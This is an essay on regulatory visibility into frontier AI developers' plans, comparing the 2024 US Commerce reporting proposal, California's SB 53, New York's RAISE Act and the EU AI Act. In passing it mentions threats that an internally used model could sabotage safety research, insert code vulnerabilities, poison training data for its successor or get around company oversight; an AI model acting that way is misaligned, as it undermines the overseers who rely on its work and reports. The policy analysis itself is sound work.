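# What regulators need to know about private AI developers' plans, and how they can learn it without running the firms

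## What developers know that regulators do not

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. Governments have started to oversee these companies because the same abilities could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and because some researchers fear that people could lose control of future systems. But most of what regulators would like to know is held inside the companies, and much of it concerns things that have not happened yet, such as a training run due to begin in the spring, a model that staff will start to use next month, or a release still under discussion. A firm's plans are decisions like these, which it has made but can still change.

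A government that wants to oversee AI developers' plans must work out how much it needs to know about them, how to get and check that information without ending up managing the companies, and what firms can reveal, and to whom, given trade secrets and competition. The answers depend on how companies make AI models and what outsiders can see of the process.

### How companies make a model, and what shows from outside

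Work on a model begins with a plan for a training run, the computation that produces the model. Months ahead, the developer decides how much computing power to use, which data to collect and what it hopes the model will be able to do. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist gave a simplified account of the next steps. The developer builds a large computer and uses it to pretrain a model on a huge collection of data, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It then draws out the abilities the model has picked up, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts at a task). Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than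 100 independent experts.

Spending on that scale produces data centres that outsiders can detect. One H100, a chip that developers use for AI, draws about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city. Satellites can pick out the buildings, their waste heat and the transmission lines that feed them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. A power meter outside the operator's control could also detect the rhythm of a training run in a site's electricity use, as the modelling in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) suggests. From this evidence, an outsider can learn where the computing power is and roughly how much there is, but not which model the firm is training, what for, or with which safeguards. Satellites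 can also detect a data centre only after someone has decided to build it.

During and after training, the developer's staff test what the model can do, whether it would help with dangerous tasks and whether the safeguards hold. Nobody outside sees this unless the firm publishes results or invites testers in. The firm's own knowledge is also limited. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear as the company's models got better at prediction, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. So before a training run, a developer can give officials only a forecast of what the finished model will be able to do, but it could give them solid answers about the size of the run, the data and the safeguards it intends to use.

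Employees often use a model well before any release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment and define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies, and some never to be released. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the internal version can also differ from the public one. Companies often keep for research "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change the company's code or launch training runs.

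Internal and public models can overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed whenever it does privileged work in the laboratory, such as generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. A model that anyone can buy may therefore also have internal uses that its customers don't know about.

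Once a model is released, outsiders can learn about it whatever the company discloses, because users report faults, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals study it. Outsiders can also see data centres being built, but the company's planning, testing and internal use of its models leave almost no trace.

### Information asymmetry

Every regulator faces some information asymmetry, meaning that the firms it regulates know things it does not. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment creates a different kind of problem, because officials cannot independently find out which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. They also describe a circular problem in which an authority normally has to establish that a company and its system fall under the rules before it can demand documents, but those documents contain the facts needed to establish this, such as the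 computing power used to develop the model. Even where reporting laws exist, as in California, New York and the European Union, regulators mostly get the company's own high-level account of its internal activities.

Companies sometimes disclose how they use their models internally, so Kwon and Casper go slightly too far when they write that internal deployment generates no outside signals. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic's that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development. But Kwon and Casper's complaint still holds in part, because in both cases the company chose what to disclose and when.

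Charnock and colleagues also list things that developers should disclose and that outsiders mostly cannot find out for themselves. These include the share of a company's internal computing that goes to internally deployed models, how long those models work without human steering (seconds, hours or days), what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews and by what method, and roughly how many employees have access. A firm could answer most of these questions in a few pages without sharing any code. Some answers could help competitors, however. Details of how a firm divides its computing power, for example, could alert them to a new pretraining run well before the release, so Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive parts only to regulators or trusted third parties.

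### When models do the research

The gap matters more as developers hand research over to their models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic built the estimate from its own work records, including Slack messages, so outsiders could not have produced it and cannot easily check it.

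Companies do this research before they release the products that regulators can see. How a company uses its best model today shapes what it will release later and how soon, as Kwon and Casper point out, so an authority that watches only releases will notice an acceleration after it has happened. Anthropic conceded in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development either, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

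A bad model in the research process could also damage the evidence that everyone relies on later. Charnock and colleagues mention manipulated safety research, vulnerabilities slipped into code and poisoned training data for the next model. The more a model helps with research, the more reason a firm has to keep it for internal use. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that developers might cut back outside access for competitive gain, though they acknowledged a "significant information gap" about how companies use their models internally.

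Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, a high level of access to judge how far AI was accelerating research at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

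METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. Even a regulator who had all the firm's files would have to make a judgement call. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may make useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. Better information about developers' plans would not remove this dilemma, but it would let officials start weighing the evidence when the developer does, which could be months earlier.

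### How visibility became a policy goal

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early call for governments to close the gap. It named three building blocks for regulating the most capable models: safety standards, ways to give regulators visibility into development, and ways to make companies comply. Regulatory visibility is a public authority's ability to learn what a firm is doing and intends to do, and to verify that information. The paper argued that regulators need it because, if they do not understand a technology, they may regulate the wrong things or write rules that do nothing or backfire.

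The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" describes four ways for regulators to get information from AI developers. Companies can volunteer it, the law can require reports, regulators or outside auditors can inspect the firms, and whistleblower protection can encourage staff to come forward. The paper also warns that a regulator's files could leak, and advises agencies to collect only what they clearly need and to show it to few people. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so some of the support for giving regulators this information came from inside the industry.

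A year later Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, worked out in more detail what companies should report and why. Reporting, they argued, would make people more aware of the risks, push developers towards safer practices because outsiders could check their claims, and equip policymakers to respond. They wanted to reduce what they called an "information deficit" between industry and government. Their example was the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts failed to address foundation models, the broad, adaptable models that frontier developers build.

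Their scheme sorted information by who should receive it. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would all learn about risks, incidents and safeguards. Only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs, including the model's architecture, computing power, data and training objectives. Kolt and colleagues admitted that a technique for making a model safer may also make it more capable, which makes it unclear whether rivals should hear about it. They said the agency receiving the information would need to be able to keep it secret, understand it and act on it independently, and they thought governments would have to build much of this capacity from scratch.

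### Knowing, objecting and choosing

A government can know about a developer's plan without having authority over it. Suppose a developer decides in January to start a training run in April with five times the computing power of its last one. If the law requires the company to report the plan, officials learn the date, the size and the intended safeguards. They can ask questions, warn other agencies or argue for extra tests, but the company can still go ahead.

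A right to object would let officials stop the run, or delay it until the company had, for example, better protection against theft. The proposal would still come from the company, so officials could not use their objection to order a larger model, or a model for drug discovery instead of a general one. To do that, they would need operational control, the power to choose what the firm does. A government would have this power if it owned a laboratory or set a private laboratory's research programme by decree.

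Anderljung and colleagues distinguished reporting, which they treated as a matter of visibility, from licensing, which they treated as a matter of compliance. They thought governments could consider increasing visibility straight away, but that licences were warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. In their example, a licence to develop models might require security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Such conditions restrict how a firm carries out its plan but leave the choice of plan to the firm.

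In practice the three powers affect one another. A licensing authority learns a lot because applicants have to explain themselves, which Anderljung and colleagues counted as an added benefit of overseeing development. Without such knowledge a veto is nearly useless, since officials who cannot tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one can only approve everything or block at random. If an authority keeps refusing until the company proposes the run the authority wanted all along, officials have in effect chosen the plan, and a company that expects this has good reason to tell them less.

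## What counts as a plan, and which plans must already be reported

If a law requires companies to report their plans, companies and officials have to agree on what a plan is. A developer that decides in January to start a training run in April has a plan, because it has made a decision that it can still change. An idea that researchers are still debating is not yet a plan, because nobody with the authority to commit the company has done so. A training run that has already begun is no longer a plan, although the company may still have plans for the rest of it.

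Companies rarely record the moment when an idea becomes a decision, but decisions leave evidence, such as a budget, reserved computing time or a date that other teams are working towards. A reporting duty could rely on that evidence, which officials could establish more easily than executives' private intentions. It also settles some awkward cases. For example, a company that has booked the computers to serve a model to customers has a plan to release it, even if staff are still arguing about the date.

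### Facts, forecasts and promises

Officials can check facts about the present if the company gives them access, such as the number of chips in a data centre or a model's score last week on a test of hacking ability. For a planned run, they can inspect only the paperwork and bookings behind it. A report about a plan can also turn out wrong without having been false. A company that reports an April start and then begins in June may have described its intentions accurately. Treating every changed plan as a misstatement would encourage companies to report late and vaguely.

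A forecast concerns something the company does not decide. The company can plan to use five times as much computing power for the April run as for the last one, but it can only forecast that the finished model will be better at finding software flaws. That forecast could turn out wrong even if the company did everything it intended. Officials can ask who approved a plan and what would make the company change it. To assess a forecast, they need the evidence and the method, and ideally a record of how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were.

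A public promise is a statement to outsiders about what the company will or won't do. Companies keep most of their plans private, and they make some promises without a plan to keep them, having assigned no staff or money. They also publish statements that sound like promises but aren't. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It treated full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable, as something to aim for. The only plan in the post was to write a framework, which OpenAI said it was working on. A regulator could not have learned from the post whether OpenAI's next run would have the documentation.

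### Four kinds of plan

Developers fix their training plans earliest because the largest runs need long preparation, though the date can still move by weeks or months. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave more room to improvise than pretraining does.

Plans for internal deployment form late and change constantly. Kwon and Casper write that a company may keep training an internal model on its own data, connect it to other systems and split it into variants for different jobs, with no customers demanding a stable version. Staff can go from trying a model to depending on it without anyone making a decision that looks like deployment. A company might therefore have a clear plan to give its staff a model in March but no plan for what the model will do for them in June.

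Release plans usually have a target date, which test results or the state of the safeguards can push back. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches, cites the Anthropic chief executive's account that the company held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. Unlike an internal use, a release is eventually public, so officials who knew the plan could compare it with the outcome.

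Safeguard plans have two layers. A developer's safety framework sets out, often long in advance, which abilities would count as dangerous and what protections they would require. The protections for a particular model depend on tests of that model, so engineers settle many of them shortly before anyone uses it and revise them when something goes wrong. Every training run, internal use and release needs its own safeguards, and a report on any of these would be of limited use if it omitted the safeguards.

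These differences affect how often a company should report. A six-month forecast suits large training runs because the company knows its plans that far ahead, but for internal use it would mostly produce guesses.

### Two cases from November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. No particular incident had prompted the delay.

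Under the definition, the November start was a plan, and Anthropic used its freedom to change it. The January start is also a plan, and it has a condition that could move it again. "At least six weeks" is closer to a promise, because the company announced it publicly and would look bad if it began in December. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the company's voluntary actions as "first steps" that it hopes to formalise over time. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that they include a 14-day wait before the company uses each new model for research on making models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that he presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. An official would therefore be unwise to rely on them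 as rules.

Outsiders have more trouble finding out about such a plan than classifying it. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The same commentary notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in the filing for its stock market listing dated 26 October, that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that the schedule did change. But readers of the filing could not tell how firm the November date had been, and if it was a loose target, the delay was a smaller sacrifice than the announcement suggested. The change of plan became public through rules written to protect investors, five weeks before the company's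 chief executive presented it as a safety measure.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a procedure that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In the research stage the model runs in an isolated environment. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk. Before staff start using the model this way, the company tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor its behaviour. Before a release, OpenAI runs further evaluations, and outside testers examine the most capable models.

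While a model is waiting for one of these reviews, its move to staff use is still a plan, because a bad result could stop it. It is no longer a plan once the model passes and staff start using it. The review rule is also one of OpenAI's safeguard plans, since the company adopted it and can rewrite it. An authority that knew a review was coming would have a good time to ask its questions, because the evidence would already be collected and the decision would still be open. Publishing the order of the stages does not show outsiders which models are approaching a review, or when.

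The definition is less useful for changes made after the review. Once staff have a model, they give it new tasks and permissions, and many of these changes involve nothing that anyone would call a company decision. A duty to report plans would miss them, so a regulator that cares about internal use also needs regular reports on how models are already being used.

### A rule that would have looked six months ahead

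The US government came close to requiring developers to report the training runs they planned. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or showed an intent to do so. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified in January 2024, and in September 2024 it proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024).

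The proposal would have required a company to email the Bureau every quarter if it was carrying out, or planned to carry out within six months, a training run using more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The same requirement would have applied to acquiring a cluster of fast-networked computers with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second, which at full speed could finish a run of that size in about twelve days. A notice due on 15 April would have covered any of these activities planned up to 15 October.

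The Bureau would then have sent the company questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to resubmit an incomplete answer, and seven days to reply to any request for clarification. The questions would have had to cover current and planned training, the security of the training process, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the holders protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

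This two-step design would have dealt with the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because companies would have identified themselves and the Bureau would have known where to send its questions. The survey would have taken companies little time. The Bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work.

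The proposal had weaknesses as a way to learn companies' plans. It did not define "plan", and a company that decided on 20 April to start a run in June would not have had to report it until July, after the run had begun. This matters less for the largest runs, which companies take longer to prepare. The proposal also contained no separate notice for internal deployment or release, no routine inspections and no power to object. Still, it would have captured cases like Anthropic's. If Anthropic had decided by mid-July to start in November, its July notice would have listed the run, since a new frontier model would almost certainly pass 10²⁶ operations. Comparing that notice with the October one could then have revealed the delay, provided the Bureau had asked for dates.

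The Bureau based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the military. It argued that the government needed to know whether the defence industry would have safe and reliable models. No statute specifically required AI developers to report, so the scheme depended on the president's order. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, and the Bureau never made the rule final.

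### What California and New York obtain

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California § 22757.12* (Counsel Stack, 2025) requires each of them to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages the dangers of using its models internally, including the danger that a model gets around the company's oversight.

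The framework is the most forward-looking document that California receives, and the law requires the company to comply with it. Its promises are general, though, so readers can learn that the company will assess a model before releasing it, but not which model or when. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it can lawfully change a rule and act on the new one before anyone outside the company finds out.

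The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". That reading is harsh, because the two documents may agree and the statutory one has legal force. But an official who wants to know how a company will make decisions would need to read both.

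A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Larger companies must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report can appear "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a company can comply by publishing it the same day. Officials learn about the safeguards from the report, but they may not learn of the release plan in advance.

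Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. A company's assessment may well discuss what it plans to do next, but the statute does not require it to.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The incident provisions, also on Counsel Stack, require the reporting form to record whether an incident involved internal use. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and companies may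 redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule would suit a law about plans, because a developer that honestly described an intention and later changed its mind would probably have little to fear, which makes it less risky to be specific.

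New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and in its amended form the law closely follows California's. It takes effect in January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has had to report under it. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, sooner than in California. The main addition to California's requirements is a disclosure statement, which a large developer must file with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York.

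A company can file before development without giving advance notice of its plans. Kwon and Casper explain that the filing identifies the company but does not describe the models the company uses internally. The company then renews the filing every two years, and could start and finish several training runs in that time.

### What the European Union obtains

Among these laws in force, the only duty that a particular training plan can trigger is in the EU's AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that training takes a lot of planning, including setting aside computing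 power in advance, so a company can know before training ends that a model will exceed the EU threshold.

The notice covers less than the 2024 Commerce proposal would have required. It must include information showing that the model meets the threshold, but it need not include a start date, a release date or the intended internal uses. Companies file it once for each model, not on a regular schedule, so an official who receives nothing for a year cannot tell whether a company had nothing to report or overlooked the duty.

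Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act, take on more detailed duties. They write a safety framework and send a Model Report with evaluation results when they place a model on the market. They must update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has gained new tools or uses more computing power to answer questions. They also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it.

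The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The power to evaluate models lets the Commission check a developer's account of its model in a way that California cannot. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but gives the state no evaluators of its own.

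| Duty | Forward-looking? | Who receives it | How often | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, 2024 (never in force) | Yes: large training runs and computing clusters, six months ahead | Bureau of Industry and Security | Every quarter | Follow-up questions, no routine inspection |
| SB 53: framework | In general terms | The public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | None required |
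| SB 53: transparency report | No | The public | At each new or substantially modified model | None required, but large developers must disclose outside evaluators' role |
| SB 53: internal-use summary | Not necessarily | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | None required |
| SB 53: incident report | No | California Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | The office reviews reports |
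| RAISE Act: disclosure statement (from January 2027) | Only in identifying the company in advance | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Every two years | Covers the company, not its models |
| RAISE Act: framework, summaries and incidents (from January 2027) | As in California | The public and the new office | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | None required |
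| EU AI Act: notice | Yes, for one model at a time | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| EU Code: Model Report | No | European Commission's AI Office | When a model goes on the market, then after material changes | Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |

### Whether the gaps for internal deployment remain

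Kwon and Casper concluded that internal deployment could escape these laws, as they stood in January 2026, because the laws' scope was unclear, their checks did not keep up with models that change continually, and officials depended on the companies for information.

Kwon and Casper object that the California and New York laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the term, so a developer cannot be sure when experiments become regulated use. California's statute still has no definition, but this matters less than they suggest. The word appears in the clause about the framework, which must describe how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively itself. The separate duty to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services has no such qualifier and covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The weakness of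 that duty is that the company has to summarise only the assessments it makes, and its own framework largely determines when it makes one.

It is also unsettled how far the EU's AI Act covers models used inside a company. Kwon and Casper think it would cover most models in operational use there, because it applies to systems that a provider puts into service for its own use, and because Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market once its provider has built it into such a system. The Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research, but they think using a model to speed up commercial AI development would not qualify. This reading is plausible, though it seems to depend on where the model is used. A company whose staff use a model only in California could argue that it has put nothing into service in Europe, and if it never sells the model there, it could also argue that it has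 no duty to notify.

Periodic reports can still miss changes to models. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, yet the company need not have disclosed anything if it judged each change too small to matter. They describe California's summaries as quarterly, but California also allows another reasonable schedule, which makes the gap slightly wider. The EU Code does better because it ties new assessments to events such as an increase in computing power or access to more tools, but the provider still judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety.

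Companies have much more current information than their reports contain. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do for its staff. Under California's law, a company with a continuous record like this sends the state an occasional summary of a risk assessment.

The largest change since January 2026 is in outsiders' access to the companies. Kwon and Casper found that neither state law gave officials a way to check a company's summaries, and neither does now, but some outsiders can see a good deal in practice. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who examine its safety work from inside the company. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the material they can receive, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions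 of models. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of run that outsiders could rarely examine a year earlier.

The assessors' limited access makes it harder for them to learn about plans. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried the story, adds that Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to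 speak to other staff. But plans tend to show up first in conversations between colleagues, so an assessor who sees the code but not those conversations will know more about what a model can do than about what the company wants to do with it.

These arrangements also depend on agreements with the companies and on commitments that OpenAI made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. SB 53 gives California's officials no right to the assessors' findings, so the state learns only what the assessors publish or a company passes on.

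In Europe, Kwon and Casper noticed that the Code requires Model Reports only for models on the market, so for a model that stays inside the company the Commission has little more than a high-level framework. The Commission can demand further documents, but again it has to know about a model before it can ask about it. The notice under Article 52 solves part of this problem by alerting the Commission that a model exists, at least where the Act applies. New York's disclosure statements will help less, because they will identify the companies to question but not the models to ask about.

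## How much information is enough

Officials in California, New York and Brussels learn only part of what developers know about their own plans, but this does not show that they need to know more. A regulator could demand every document a company holds and still make the same decisions, with a delay while its staff read the documents.

Officials need a piece of information if some possible answer would change what they do and would reach them in time to matter. For example, officials who hear of a planned training run might be able to let it go ahead, ask for more safety tests or require better protection against theft. If they would treat the run the same way whether the data centre ran on gas or nuclear power, they don't need to know the power source to oversee safety. They do need to know how well the company protects the model, because a bad enough answer would lead them to require better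 protection, even if most answers are reassuring.

How much information is enough depends on what officials have the power to do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for four AI institutions, describes a path in which companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, might later have to submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need approval. Officials who only receive notices can prepare for a new model knowing little more than its date and size. To judge a risk assessment, they would need evidence about the model's expected abilities and risks, the company's security and its plans for testing.

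American agencies already face a weaker version of this test when they collect information from the public. The U.S. Senate, in a report on changes to the Paperwork Reduction Act, called need and "practical utility" the Act's fundamental standards. The Act defines practical utility as an agency's ability to use information, particularly to process it in a timely and useful way. An agency could meet that definition by reading every report promptly, even if nothing in them could change its decisions.

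### A worked example

The burden of gathering more information can outweigh the benefit, as a small calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that 5% of the plans a regulator oversees are dangerous, and that a dangerous plan causes 100 units of harm if nobody intervenes. Intervening prevents that harm but imposes a burden of 8 units, which includes the officials' time, the company's delay and whatever the public loses by waiting.

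Without a report, the regulator cannot tell the plans apart. Intervening in all of them would mean a loss of 8 per plan, while doing nothing means an expected loss of 5 per plan (5% of 100), so the regulator does nothing.

Now suppose that companies must file a short report, which catches 80% of dangerous plans and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The regulator intervenes in 40 dangerous plans and 95 safe ones, and these 135 interventions, at 8 each, come to 1,080. The ten dangerous plans that the report misses cause harm of 1,000. The total is 2,080, or 2.08 per plan, so the report saves 2.92 per plan even though most of its warnings are false alarms.

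A fuller report catches more of the dangerous plans (90%) and wrongly flags fewer of the safe ones (8%). The regulator intervenes 121 times, at a cost of 968, and the five missed plans cause harm of 500, so the total is about 1.47 per plan. That is only 0.61 less than with the short report. If handling the extra material costs 1 per plan, including the risk that a leak helps thieves or rivals, the regulator should settle for the short report. Even a perfect report would leave a cost of 0.4 per plan, because the regulator would still have to intervene in the dangerous ones. No report could therefore save more than 4.6 per plan, and the short one saves nearly two-thirds of that.

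The reports are useful because they can change whether the regulator should intervene. Intervention is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds 8%, because at 8% the expected harm (8% of 100) equals the cost of intervening. A flag in the short report raises the chance from 5% to about 30%, and no flag lowers it to about 1%. An extra item that could raise the chance only to 7% might interest officials but would not change their decision.

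Higher stakes can reverse the comparison between the two reports. If a dangerous plan causes harm of 1,000, a regulator without a report will intervene every time, at a cost of 8 per plan. The short report is worthless here, because even a plan it does not flag has an expected harm of about 12, so officials would intervene anyway. The fuller report lowers that figure to less than 6, so officials can leave unflagged plans alone. This cuts the expected loss per plan from 8 to about 6, a saving of about 2, which exceeds the handling cost of 1. When the possible harm is catastrophic, detailed reports may spare companies many interventions.

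Real regulators don't have these numbers, because nobody has measured how often frontier training runs are dangerous or how well any report would identify the dangerous ones. Intervention also rarely removes all of a risk. One report may inform several decisions, such as when to schedule government tests and whether to warn electricity companies about a new hacking tool, which makes it more valuable than a calculation based on one decision would suggest. Officials can use the example to compare reports, but not to decide how long a report should be.

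### Reports that come too late

A report that arrives after the company has acted is worth nothing for a decision about that action, however accurate. It may still help with later decisions, for example by showing how good the company's forecasts are. In the example, if the short report arrived when intervention could prevent only half the harm, it would save 0.92 per plan, less than a third of its original value.

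Officials also need time to understand what they receive. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control partly as the capacity to act while intervention can still alter the outcome. It calls for developers to publish how long a system takes to build and how long it takes to check. If officials need a month to assess a safety report and a company sends it a week before training starts, they will finish about three weeks after training has begun.

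Internal use makes the timing of reports particularly hard. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. A report at the announcement would have come at least six weeks too late to inform decisions about the model's first internal uses, and a quarterly report could also have missed the whole period.

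Maheshwari and colleagues therefore want a company to write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They acknowledge that officials can enforce a fixed schedule more easily, while a duty triggered by events relies on companies to monitor themselves. They leave "significant change" for others to define, though they mention one candidate, a change that invalidates the company's last published safety case. Combining scheduled and event-triggered reports is sensible, but a report filed on the day staff get a new model would be too late for officials who wanted extra tests first, so for the biggest jumps in ability the report has to come before wide internal use.

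### How the type of rule changes the answer

What officials need to know also depends on what the law requires of companies. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Some rules fix the steps a firm must take, while others set a result and let the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules require the firm to analyse its own risks, plan how to control them and, usually, follow the plan.

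A fixed requirement for AI developers might be that two employees must approve any copying of a model's weights. Officials would need evidence that the company had this control and used it, but could ignore its wider strategy. An outcome standard might require a model to refuse nearly all requests for help with biological weapons in a set test. Officials would need the test results but not the training method. Under a management-based rule, officials would have to understand the company's reasoning, including which dangers it considered, why it chose its safeguards and what it would do if they failed.

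According to Coglianese and Lazer, fixed requirements suit industries where firms work in similar ways and technology is stable, and outcome standards suit cases where governments can measure results cheaply. Management-based rules are most justified where neither is true. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. There are only a few developers, but their methods change quickly, and officials cannot wait for catastrophes to happen before judging the results. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for management-based rules for AI in general because its uses and risks vary too much for uniform standards. They would still allow specific rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details to someone who asks about self-harm. They also suggest that regulators could inspect a firm's risk documentation and relevant data and training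 information.

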